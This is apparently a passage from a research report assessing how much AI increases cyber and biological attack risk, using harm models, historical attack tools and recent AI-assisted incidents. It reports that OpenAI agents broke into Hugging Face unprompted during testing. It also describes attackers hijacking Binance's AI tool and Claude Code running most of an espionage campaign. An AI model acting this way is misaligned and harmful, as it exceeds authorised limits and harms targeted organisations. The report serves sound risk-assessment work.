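The chance of success here applies to the attempts that AI adds. The calculation is for a hypothetical case in which anyone could use an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface.

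| Attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Low-skill, high-volume (tiers 1 and 2) | $49.65 billion |
| Skilled criminal groups (tier 3) | $18.0 billion |
| The most capable attackers (tiers 4 and 5) | About $0.25 billion |
| All tiers | $67.9 billion |

About 73% of the total comes from the two lowest tiers, which include phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. This share follows from the paper's inputs, so it isn't evidence that cheap, familiar attacks are the main danger. The paper starts from the estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year and divides this sum among the ten categories, with $260 billion going to the two lowest tiers. It then assumes that AI increases attempts by 10% to 20% in these tiers, compared with 2% to 5% in the top two.

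The $500 billion comes from other researchers, but the way the paper divides it and most of the effects it assumes for AI are its own priors, or provisional judgements. The paper describes the dominance of common attacks as "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". It includes no Monte Carlo simulation, so the total has no uncertainty range. The total is proportional to the starting estimate of existing damage, so it would be $13.6 billion if that estimate were $100 billion and $135.8 billion if it were $1 trillion.

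The calculation also favours cost-lowering uplift by design. It holds damage per success fixed, so an AI system that made each attack more destructive would add nothing to the estimate through that term. It also calculates new attempts as a proportion of existing ones, so a type of attack that does not yet occur contributes zero. This could be more misleading than SaferAI's undefined ratio, because readers may find a zero reassuring.

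The formula also omits some cost-lowering uplift. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, and AI adds 200 attempts with a 15% chance. The added attempts produce 30 successes. If AI also raised the chance to 15% for the original 1,000 attempts, those would produce 50 more successes, which the formula leaves out.

The total depends surprisingly little on what AI systems can do in tests. The authors recalculated it using results from The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range on which they base their proposed threshold:

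| Full completions of the range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| None | $49.9 billion |

Only the tier 3 figure changes. The estimate for common attacks is the same even for an AI system that never finishes the range, so that estimate can't show how much harm a company would prevent by restricting a model after it first completes the range. The paper bases its proposed threshold on the change in capability itself and says the threshold would stand if the harm figures were revised.

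The tier 3 figure is also uncertain. It relies on a 60% chance of success against real companies, based on six completions in ten runs, although the range has no active defenders. Multiplying step-by-step probabilities, mostly from SaferAI's small-firm ransomware model, gives 8.4% instead. The paper acknowledges this roughly sevenfold difference but does not resolve it.

They were more thorough in testing their assumption that defenders gain nothing from AI. They reduced the harm from the two lowest tiers by several amounts, since they believe defensive AI is most mature there:

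| Harm from tiers 1 and 2 that defenders prevent | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

Preventing all of it would still leave about $18.25 billion from the higher tiers. The paper compares its totals with the $1 billion damage threshold in California's SB 53, but only as a rough reference, because the threshold applies to a single incident and the totals are annual.

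In the risk model, access to the AI system affects harm much more than defence does. The authors assume that publishing the system's weights, the files needed to run it, would double the harm to $135.8 billion, and that restricting access to vetted users would cut it to $0.32 billion. These figures are again their priors, and no audit has shown that vetting works nearly so well. To bring the central estimate below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

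### Why biology has no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same approach to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, but did not produce a number. Analysts have at least some data on how often cyberattacks occur, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate of sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so there is no useful record of any of the three for such attacks.

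Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks still sets an upper bound on the risk. For instance, if a type of attack had not happened in 30 years, an analyst could be 95% confident that its average rate during that time was below about one a decade. But the true rate could be one a century or one in ten thousand years, so the bound gives no firm baseline for calculating uplift.

A suitable test is also missing. It would need to cover an attack from planning to completion, have been validated by the wider research community, and not already be saturated by the best models. Cyber ranges come close to this for computer intrusions, but the paper found no biological evaluation that met all three conditions. Knowledge tests cover the early, informational stages best, and some are already saturated.

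The nearest equivalent is a series of trials in which Anthropic compared experts working with and without its models. The experts' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, which is just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Outside researchers can't replicate the trials, which were small, and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later drop could be noise.

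The third gap is in expert judgement. Specialists have estimated parts of the problem before, but no published study gives validated estimates for every stage against an explicit baseline without AI. Those estimates are essential because the probabilities of success at each stage multiply. Much better information may barely change the overall chance of success while practical barriers remain high, though the paper cautions that laboratory automation and biological design tools may be lowering those barriers.

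They do describe what a future threshold could look like. Experts would estimate uplift at each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation would combine their estimates. Stronger safeguards would apply if the chance of a complete attack rose by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The increase would have to come from the practical stages that currently limit attackers, because gains in information alone might leave the overall chance almost unchanged. No one has yet published the estimates the rule would need for those stages.

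## What earlier commoditised attack tools did

Risk models rely on guesses about how many people will take up a cheaper attack and how much damage they will do with it. Earlier attack tools provide a partial check on those guesses. For well over a decade, criminals have been able to rent or download tools they could not have built, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

Recorded attacks can increase because a tool became cheaper, more targets came online, or someone started counting more carefully. The most useful cases are those where a tool appeared or disappeared on a known date, because we can compare the periods before and after.

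### Denial of service for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks by subscription to people with little or no technical skill. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) put the typical price at $10 to $20 a month for attacks strong enough to knock out a home connection or a website without specialist protection.

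Most booter customers seem to be young and inexperienced. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) logged 2.7 million visits, some by bots, to booter sites that police had seized or set up as decoys. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but only about 2% of the visits came through a proxy that hid the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, an anonymity network. Teenagers have used booters to disrupt online exams, and video game players use them to knock opponents offline.

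Each booter attack usually does little harm. A typical one lasts five to ten minutes and is often too weak to shut down a major site. Booters slightly raised the ceiling on what a great many novices could do.

Attacks grew by about 1% a week between June 2016 and April 2019, or roughly two-thirds a year, in a statistical model by Collier and colleagues. They counted attacks with decoy computers, which attackers mistake for machines they can exploit, and checked the results against the running totals that booters publish on their own sites. Evidence from the UK suggested to them that the growth came from new users rather than from existing users attacking more often. In the expected-harm formula, that is a rise in the number of actors.

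Cloudflare, which protects websites against denial-of-service attacks, blocked 18.2 million of them at the network level in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier (Cloudflare, 2026). Of these, 96% ended within ten minutes and 98% stayed below one gigabit per second, a pattern the company associates with booters. Cloudflare sees only attacks on its own network, so part of the increase could come from changes in its customer base.

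The largest attacks have followed a different trend. According to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, very large attacks increased by 700% in 2025, and one reached a record 31.4 terabits per second. In 2026, the number of attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third, even though small attacks were far more common than a year before. Cloudflare suggests that the drop may reflect police action against four large botnets (networks of hijacked devices). But the police acted before the quarter with 805 attacks, so the timing only weakly supports that explanation.

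### Attacks before and after police action

A police takedown temporarily reverses cost-lowering uplift by making a cheap tool harder to find. If attacks then fall, the tool's availability probably caused some of the earlier ones. Using data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, Collier and colleagues identified five periods in which attacks fell significantly below the expected trend, and matched each to an event.

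| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of the Mirai botnet's creators and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

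Because the researchers began with the drops and then looked for causes, the table leaves out police and court actions that had no visible effect. For example, the widely reported sentencing of another booter's operator in April 2017 does not coincide with any of the five drops. The effects also differed between countries. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in retaliation against the Dutch police who had led the operation.

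In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined the December 2018 action using separate data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic.

Better evidence of cause comes from an advertising campaign. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for search adverts warning people in the UK who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing, with the trend on Collier and colleagues' index falling from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the trend for American targets rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The United States is a rough control group because the two countries share a language and many online communities. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, though similar adverts elsewhere in Europe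 had mixed results.

The adverts seem to have worked by telling potential customers that booting was a crime, which many had not believed. They did not make attacks more expensive or harder to carry out. If the warning deterred people despite the low price, an estimate of volume uplift based only on cost would have missed this effect.

In December 2022, police in several countries seized the websites of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu and colleagues estimated the effect with four separate counts of attacks. As a comparison, they estimated the change around the previous Christmas, when there was no takedown. Their regression results imply the following changes:

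| Count | December 2022, with takedown | Christmas 2021, without |
|---|---|---|
| First decoy network | −39% | −37% |
| Second decoy network | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Security company's alerts, for the kind of attack booters favour | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

All four counts fell significantly after the takedown, but two of them fell about as much in the year without a takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate, a 20% to 40% fall in attacks worldwide, as an upper bound on the takedown's effect. The drop lasted about six weeks at most.

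The supply of attacks was easy to rebuild. Of the 48 seized booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The revived sites drew 80% to 90% less traffic than before, but new booters appeared, and the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, had escaped seizure. When police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all of them returned and the number of attacks hardly changed.

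Police are still acting against DDoS-for-hire services. In April 2026, they seized 53 domains and obtained data on more than 3 million user accounts (Paganini, 2026, *Operation PowerOFF*). *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a "prevention phase" that again includes search adverts aimed at young people. In September, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, a service with more than 550,000 users, having already taken one of its domains in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*).

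Together, the takedowns are fair evidence that easy access to a tool increases attacks. They are also evidence that removing individual suppliers has little lasting effect when others can replace them within days.

### Exploit kits and published attack code

Exploit kits were rented software packages that infected the computers of people who visited a malicious web page. A few skilled developers did the difficult work and spread its cost over many customers, who did not need to understand the flaws they were exploiting.

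Blackhole was the leading kit until Russian police arrested its author in 2013. Rivals soon replaced it, and by 2015 Angler led the market. Angler disappeared in June 2016, shortly after Russian police arrested about 50 people in a banking malware case. Two other major kits closed or withdrew from open sale the same year, and no successor reached Angler's scale.

Arrests alone don't fully explain the decline, because the trade had recovered from the arrest in 2013. By 2016, browsers were updating themselves automatically and phasing out Adobe Flash, a plug-in the kits had relied on heavily. Each attempt was therefore less likely to succeed, so a kit could lose most of its value even if it stayed cheap to rent. This explanation fits the timing, but total harm may not have fallen as much as exploit-kit infections did, because the kits delivered other criminals' malware, and those criminals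 could send it by email instead.

Publishing attack code makes it free. The code for Mirai, a botnet made from hijacked household devices, appeared on HackForums on 30 September 2016, just after its creators had used it for what was then the largest denial-of-service attack on record. Three weeks after the release, attackers used a Mirai botnet for an even larger attack on Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, causing outages at Twitter, PayPal and Netflix. Of the attack traffic Cloudflare blocked at the network level in the third quarter of 2026, it classed 46.5% by volume as Mirai.

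The release clearly gave many people a tool they had not had before. The damage it added is harder to estimate, because the record attack came before the release and some later users might have written or bought something similar.

A broader study, *Before We Knew It* (2012) by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, used records from 11 million computers to trace 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times. That is consistent with published knowledge spreading attacks to less capable people. But disclosure also helps security companies recognise attacks, so some of the increase may come from better detection. The study measured the effect of disclosing a flaw, not of publishing working attack code. The effect of code is also hard to isolate, because people tend to publish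 it for the flaws that matter most, and attackers would probably have favoured many of those anyway.

### How much of cybercrime was for sale

Booters and exploit kits were successfully commoditised, so they may give an exaggerated idea of how much a would-be criminal could buy. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) looked more widely, searching eight anonymous online marketplaces between 2011 and 2017 for 13 components that criminal businesses need, such as malware, hosting and ways of turning stolen data into cash.

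They found regular offers for ten of the components and essentially none for the other three, one of which was customer support for victims. The sums involved were small, apart from one category:

| Component | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7.86 million |
| Websites and related services | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,000 |
| Malware, including remote-access tools and phone apps | 559 | $86,000 |
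| Phone services | 261 | $75,000 |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 |
| Exploits | 115 | $18,000 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |

Cash-out goods and services made up about 93% of total revenue. Much of this was stolen card details, along with guides, payment accounts and currency exchange. Malware, botnets and exploits together brought in only about $151,000 in six years, or less than 2%. The exploits on offer were mostly ordinary, with a median price of about $5, while rare and valuable exploits were traded privately.

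These figures are minimums because van Wegberg and colleagues counted customer reviews as a proxy for sales. For AlphaBay, the largest marketplace, their method gives total sales, including drugs, of $223 million, while American prosecutors put deposits at about $450 million. Even if every figure in the table were doubled, the trade in attack tools would still be very small.

A more serious limitation is that the study probably misses much of the trade in complete packages. Booters sell subscriptions and many ransomware developers share profits with their customers, and neither arrangement suits this type of marketplace. The study is better evidence about components sold separately.

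Van Wegberg and colleagues' main conclusion is that some essential parts of a ransomware business were still hard to buy and that entry barriers remained. The FBI had put ransomware's profits at more than $1 billion in 2016, and the parts needed for such an operation appeared to be on sale. If buying the parts were enough, profits on that scale should have attracted newcomers and made sales of the parts soar. The researchers infer that barriers remained because sales grew, but not nearly that fast.

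Successful gangs may instead have made their own tools or traded them through private contacts, which the researchers also consider likely for complex crimes. In either case, a newcomer could not buy everything an established gang had. Where tools were fully commoditised, as with booters, they seemed mainly to attract people with personal grudges and rivalries rather than new criminal businesses.

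### Ransomware sold as a service

In ransomware as a service, a developer provides the malicious software, affiliates carry out the attacks, and the two share the proceeds. Affiliates avoid the cost of developing the software, but they still have to get into a victim's network and persuade the victim to pay.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the best-known figures on payments. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* report its findings for 2025:

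| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks claimed by gangs | | 50% more than in 2024 |
| Share of victims who paid | 63.8% | about 28% |
| Total payments traced | $892 million | $820 million, likely to rise to about $900 million |
| Median payment | about $13,000 | nearly $60,000 |

The share of victims who paid had already fallen from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023. The 2025 total will probably rise because Chainalysis keeps linking payments to gangs after the year ends.

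Attacks increased by half while the criminals' income barely changed. If all these figures describe the same group of victims, about a third fewer victims paid in 2025, and the average payment rose by between 36% and 49%. The median rose to nearly five times its previous level. It may have risen more than the average because small payments became rarer, or because the figures cover different groups of victims.

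Total harm can rise while payments stay flat, because a company that refuses to pay may still lose weeks of business and have to rebuild its systems, and the payment total leaves out those losses. But gangs have a reason to exaggerate the number of attacks they claim. With attacks up, payments flat and the remaining losses unmeasured, total harm has probably risen, but by an unknown amount.

The figures also do not isolate the effect of selling ransomware as a service. That model, well established before 2025, is unlikely to explain a sudden 50% rise by itself. The rise could also come from new gangs, greater use of AI, or attackers targeting more victims to make up for lower payment rates. Police pressure has had limited lasting effect on some groups. Vu and colleagues note that LockBit, a prominent ransomware group, resurfaced a week after an international operation against it.

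### Leaked state tools

In April 2017, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and could help malware spread rapidly between computers. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it.

Two major attacks followed within three months. In May, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. In June, NotPetya started in Ukraine and spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. A White House estimate put its total damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korean hackers and NotPetya to the Russian military.

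Booters produced millions of small attacks, whereas the leak is remembered mainly for two very large ones, WannaCry and NotPetya. NotPetya alone caused damage worth about 12 times the ransomware payments traced so far for 2025, though that comparison leaves out ransomware victims' other losses. Profit did not drive the damage. WannaCry's ransom demands brought in only around $140,000, and NotPetya was built to destroy data rather than to earn money. A model that predicts attacks from expected revenue would have given little warning of either.

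The causal evidence is stronger than for booters in one respect, because investigators could recognise the leaked exploit in both WannaCry and NotPetya. It is less certain how much damage there would have been without the exploit, since NotPetya also had other ways of spreading and Russian military hackers were highly capable before the leak. WannaCry is the clearer case of ceiling-raising uplift for an actor, because its creators gained a means of spreading it that they had apparently not developed themselves.

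The National Security Agency already had the tool, so the leak did not, strictly speaking, raise the world's ceiling. But the agency had kept it for espionage, and the new users let it spread out of control. Giving an existing ability to a more reckless actor can therefore greatly increase the worst damage likely to occur, even if the most capable actor gains nothing.

### Biological weapons programmes

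There have been very few biological attacks, although people have predicted since the 1980s that one new technique after another, from DNA synthesis to gene editing, would put biological weapons within reach of untrained groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that these predictions misunderstood the main obstacles to earlier programmes, which were practical skill and organisation, and that better technology did not remove them.

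Her central example is the Soviet anthrax weapon, which scientists at one institute designed and a facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce. The Stepnogorsk staff received samples and extensive written instructions but still took five years to achieve production. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the original institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The Soviet smallpox weapon also required its designers' help on site.

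These employees of a large state programme had far more support than a small group of amateurs would have. Their difficulties are good evidence that detailed instructions were not enough, but weaker evidence about how much skill a less ambitious attack would take, because the Soviet programme had to meet military requirements.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. Some belongs to individuals, who may not realise that a habit of theirs is essential. Some belongs to a team as a whole and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some is part of how an organisation arranges its work. A weapons programme also has to complete several stages that require different skills, and she objects that most assessments of new technology consider only the first stage. Secrecy makes all of this harder because measures that prevent detection also hinder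 learning. Programmes have stopped work or moved their equipment because of the threat of an inspection or police attention.

Her account fits the absence of a wave of attacks, but so do other explanations. Few people may have wanted to use such weapons, and fear of being caught or of harming their own side may have put off others. Booters, by contrast, could draw on many teenagers who wanted to attack someone. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a biological attack if it became easy, so nobody can tell from history how much of the protection came from difficulty and how much from lack of interest. The known programmes are also not a random sample, since some covert efforts may never have been discovered.

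Those who expect AI to be different from earlier technologies reply that it can not only supply a recipe but also give step-by-step guidance and help a user work out what went wrong. In the Soviet case, experts who could respond to problems on site closed the gaps in knowledge, and an AI system might provide part of that help.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that AI systems have made critical errors in their instructions, and that a user without training can't tell good advice from bad. She adds that even correct written advice does not give a person laboratory skills or adapt a process to local conditions. She accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but says they would still have to test its suggestions in practice.

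Her first answer may become less persuasive as AI improves, since models from 2026 already give more accurate laboratory advice than those in Active Site's trial. Her second answer depends less on the quality of the advice. The Soviet visitors worked alongside the local staff, and by her account such contact can pass on skills neither person is aware of. She recommends studying what scientists can do with AI in their experiments, including where they get stuck, before deciding which barriers it has lowered.

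## What recorded AI-assisted attacks show

Since early 2025, criminals and spies have used AI often enough to leave a public record, nearly all of it about computer intrusions. The record consists mainly of AI companies' reports on banned users, warnings from security agencies, and counts of breaches. It provides good evidence that attackers now use familiar methods faster and against more targets, but there is much less evidence that AI has given anyone a new kind of attack.

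### Accounts banned for misuse

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' tactics that the SaferAI team also used. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

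They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. The expected-harm formula multiplies its terms, but they added theirs so that a user who built working malware would attract attention even without a known victim. They acknowledge the drawback that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

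The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Requests to build attack tools fell by 12%, while requests to look for user accounts on a network, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%. The median user still applied the model to 16 techniques, so users were moving towards more dangerous stages of an attack without using more techniques. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network.

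Guru and colleagues conclude that people with low or moderate skill are starting to use AI in live operations. If so, AI has raised the ceiling on what those people can do. But nobody knows what the same users could have done without Claude, and asking for help with a stage of an attack doesn't mean the help worked.

The risk scores could also have risen without any increase in dangerous users. Suppose Anthropic documented 300 accounts in the first half and 179 in the second, with 100 at medium risk or higher each time. The share at medium risk or higher would rise from 33% to 56% only because Anthropic documented fewer low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the change. They also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a change in shares within a selected sample cannot establish that.

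All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category. This is weaker evidence against new methods than it seems, because the researchers were sorting activity into a fixed list. They point out that the list has no entry for an AI system that runs many stages of an attack by itself, and they think the use of such systems distinguishes the most dangerous users.

Google and OpenAI drew similar conclusions in 2025 from how attackers used their models. In January, Google reported that hacking groups were becoming more productive with Gemini but had not yet developed new capabilities. In October, OpenAI reported that attackers were adding its models to old methods to work faster. Google changed its assessment in November, when it described malware that queries a language model while running, some of it still experimental.

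Lee Kwang-wook (2026) gives a second-hand account of a more recent Google case in the Korean legal column *AI & Law*. According to Lee, Google disclosed in September 2026 that an intruder in a cloud system had used AI to plan, build and carry out a large theft of login details in under six hours. Criminals have stolen login details in bulk for years, so the case stands out for its speed.

Each company sees only the people who use its own models. It also has commercial reasons to show that it catches misuse and to play down how much its models help attackers.

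### The official warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software designed for authorised security testing. An operator sets a goal, and an AI model plans the steps, runs the tools and decides what to try next.

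According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the tools gave the typical attacker "no new capability". Officials quoted by Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, said the change was in how quickly and persistently attackers could work at low cost.

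This closely matches the definition of cost-lowering uplift, yet the NCSC also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if an attacker who checks everything finds weaknesses that a person would have missed. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that AI can now find in minutes. The organisation was always vulnerable to this familiar attack, but in practice nobody was carrying it out.

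Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had been more cautious. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping to uncover large numbers of software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Timing may explain the difference, since that statement accompanied an annual review of the year to August. AI-assisted attacks could also rise sharply while the total hardly changes, if existing attackers are replacing their old tools. A count of attacks that used AI can't show how many would have happened anyway.

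American agencies issued similar warnings in early December. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) notes that CISA gave no count and did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones. CISA, too, described attackers using the same methods faster and against more organisations.

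On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of largely automated campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order requires the term "super intelligence" for AI, so the FBI's title does not refer to a more advanced technology. The FBI named no victims or culprits.

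Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, a free tool that attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October. A survey found 8,427 copies visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to legitimate researchers, but the removal did not stop the tool from spreading, much as new booters replaced the ones police had seized.

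Security companies have published more figures than the governments. According to The Hacker News, CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign in which a group based in China targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. Microsoft described another group, aligned with the Chinese state, whose AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, that group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

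Nine of the 200 attempts succeeded, a rate below 5%. Irregular thought such low rates suited criminals rather than intelligence services, but this group targeted 200 organisations at once, including several foreign ministries, which is closer to how criminals operate. Carlini and colleagues had expected AI to change little for governments, yet these campaigns suggest that well-resourced groups also value being able to attack more targets.

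### Japan's reported breaches

The most striking figures of the autumn come from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, which collects reports of data breaches from companies. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the number of incidents involving unauthorised access:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
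|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to September 2026 | 1,264 | 6.9 |
| September 2026 alone | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate had already doubled before October and then rose fivefold in a few weeks. Ordinary variation can't explain a jump of that size. The worst breaches did not become less severe as the number grew. Four breaches in those 16 days each affected more than 10 million people, compared with two in the previous six months.

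It is less clear that AI was responsible. Nippon.com writes only that many of the breaches "are thought to" have involved AI tools, and the commission's count does not separate those that did. One break-in at a cloud provider can also lead to reports from several of its customers, so the 830 reports may represent far fewer attacks. Companies have to report within three to five days of discovering a breach, which may be long after it happened. Publicity could therefore prompt companies to check their systems and report older intrusions.

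The commission had never released preliminary figures before, so there is no record of how much such figures usually change. These figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the total is too low. The widely quoted figure of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the rise to AI removing an obstacle that used to protect Japanese companies, which was that few foreign hackers knew Japanese. This would be target uplift, because old methods would work on new victims. The explanation is more convincing for attacks that deceive employees than for automated searches for exposed software, where language matters much less.

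### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. That is more than seven times the ransomware payments Chainalysis has traced for all of 2025, so if AI made the theft possible, it would be the strongest case yet of AI raising the damage from a single attack.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterwards that AI was making hacking "so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Zhao has an obvious interest in an explanation that puts less blame on the exchange's security. Lee, writing four days after the theft, thought the attackers had probably used AI but noted that nobody had confirmed it. Roberts, in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (2026), was alarmed by the attack's scale and sophistication but treated the boost from AI as still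 to come.

Binance then published its own findings. Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that hijacking the tool was the only new element and that the other steps did not need AI.

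If Segal is right, the attackers got in through the victim's use of AI rather than their own, so the theft is not an example of uplift. Testing how well a model can attack networks would not have predicted the theft. The company would have needed to test how easily an outsider could take control of the AI tools its staff used.

### Operations run largely by AI

The best evidence of something new is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers gave Claude Code ordinary security tools and used it to explore networks, break into them, move between machines and steal data. They compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic estimated at the time that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work.

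In the study by Guru and colleagues, this group received the maximum risk score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users had each used about as many, and some low-risk users had used more. The group stood out because it had the AI carry out the stages in sequence and decide what to do next, while most other users asked for help with separate pieces of work.

Whether this was a new kind of attack depends on whether it is compared with what others had done or with what these attackers could have done without AI. The techniques were known, and skilled teams had carried out similar campaigns before. The AI raised these attackers' ceiling only if they could not have assembled such a team, and the published account does not establish that they couldn't. OpenAI's agents acted more autonomously in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing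 them, though this was an accident during testing and not misuse.

This kind of delegation has since become more common. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui told a conference in November 2026 that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker chose the target and gave the agent only basic instructions. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Johnson reports that Loui also said older, freely available models with weak safeguards were good enough for many groups. Restrictions on the newest models would do little to stop those groups.

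There is less public evidence of attackers using AI to find previously unknown flaws. AI can certainly find them, but the examples come from defenders and testers. Large technology companies are now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand in one month. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after two models solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

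One reason may be that attackers rarely need an unknown flaw. The NCSC says in its annual report that even groups linked to states often get in through flaws for which a fix already exists. Defenders who use AI to find flaws may add to the supply, because each fix reveals a weakness in every system that has not yet installed it. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record. The NCSC had earlier predicted that, by 2027, AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without up-to-date fixes. This would mean more attacks of a familiar kind, even if AI found many of the flaws.

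Another possibility is that attackers do use AI to find unknown flaws and nobody has noticed.

### Attacks that leave no sign of AI

AI companies can see how people use the models they host, but not how people use open models on their own computers. The NCSC says attackers now rely on cheap open models and on illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. If the more careful attackers switch first, a growing share of the accounts that companies ban will belong to less careful attackers.

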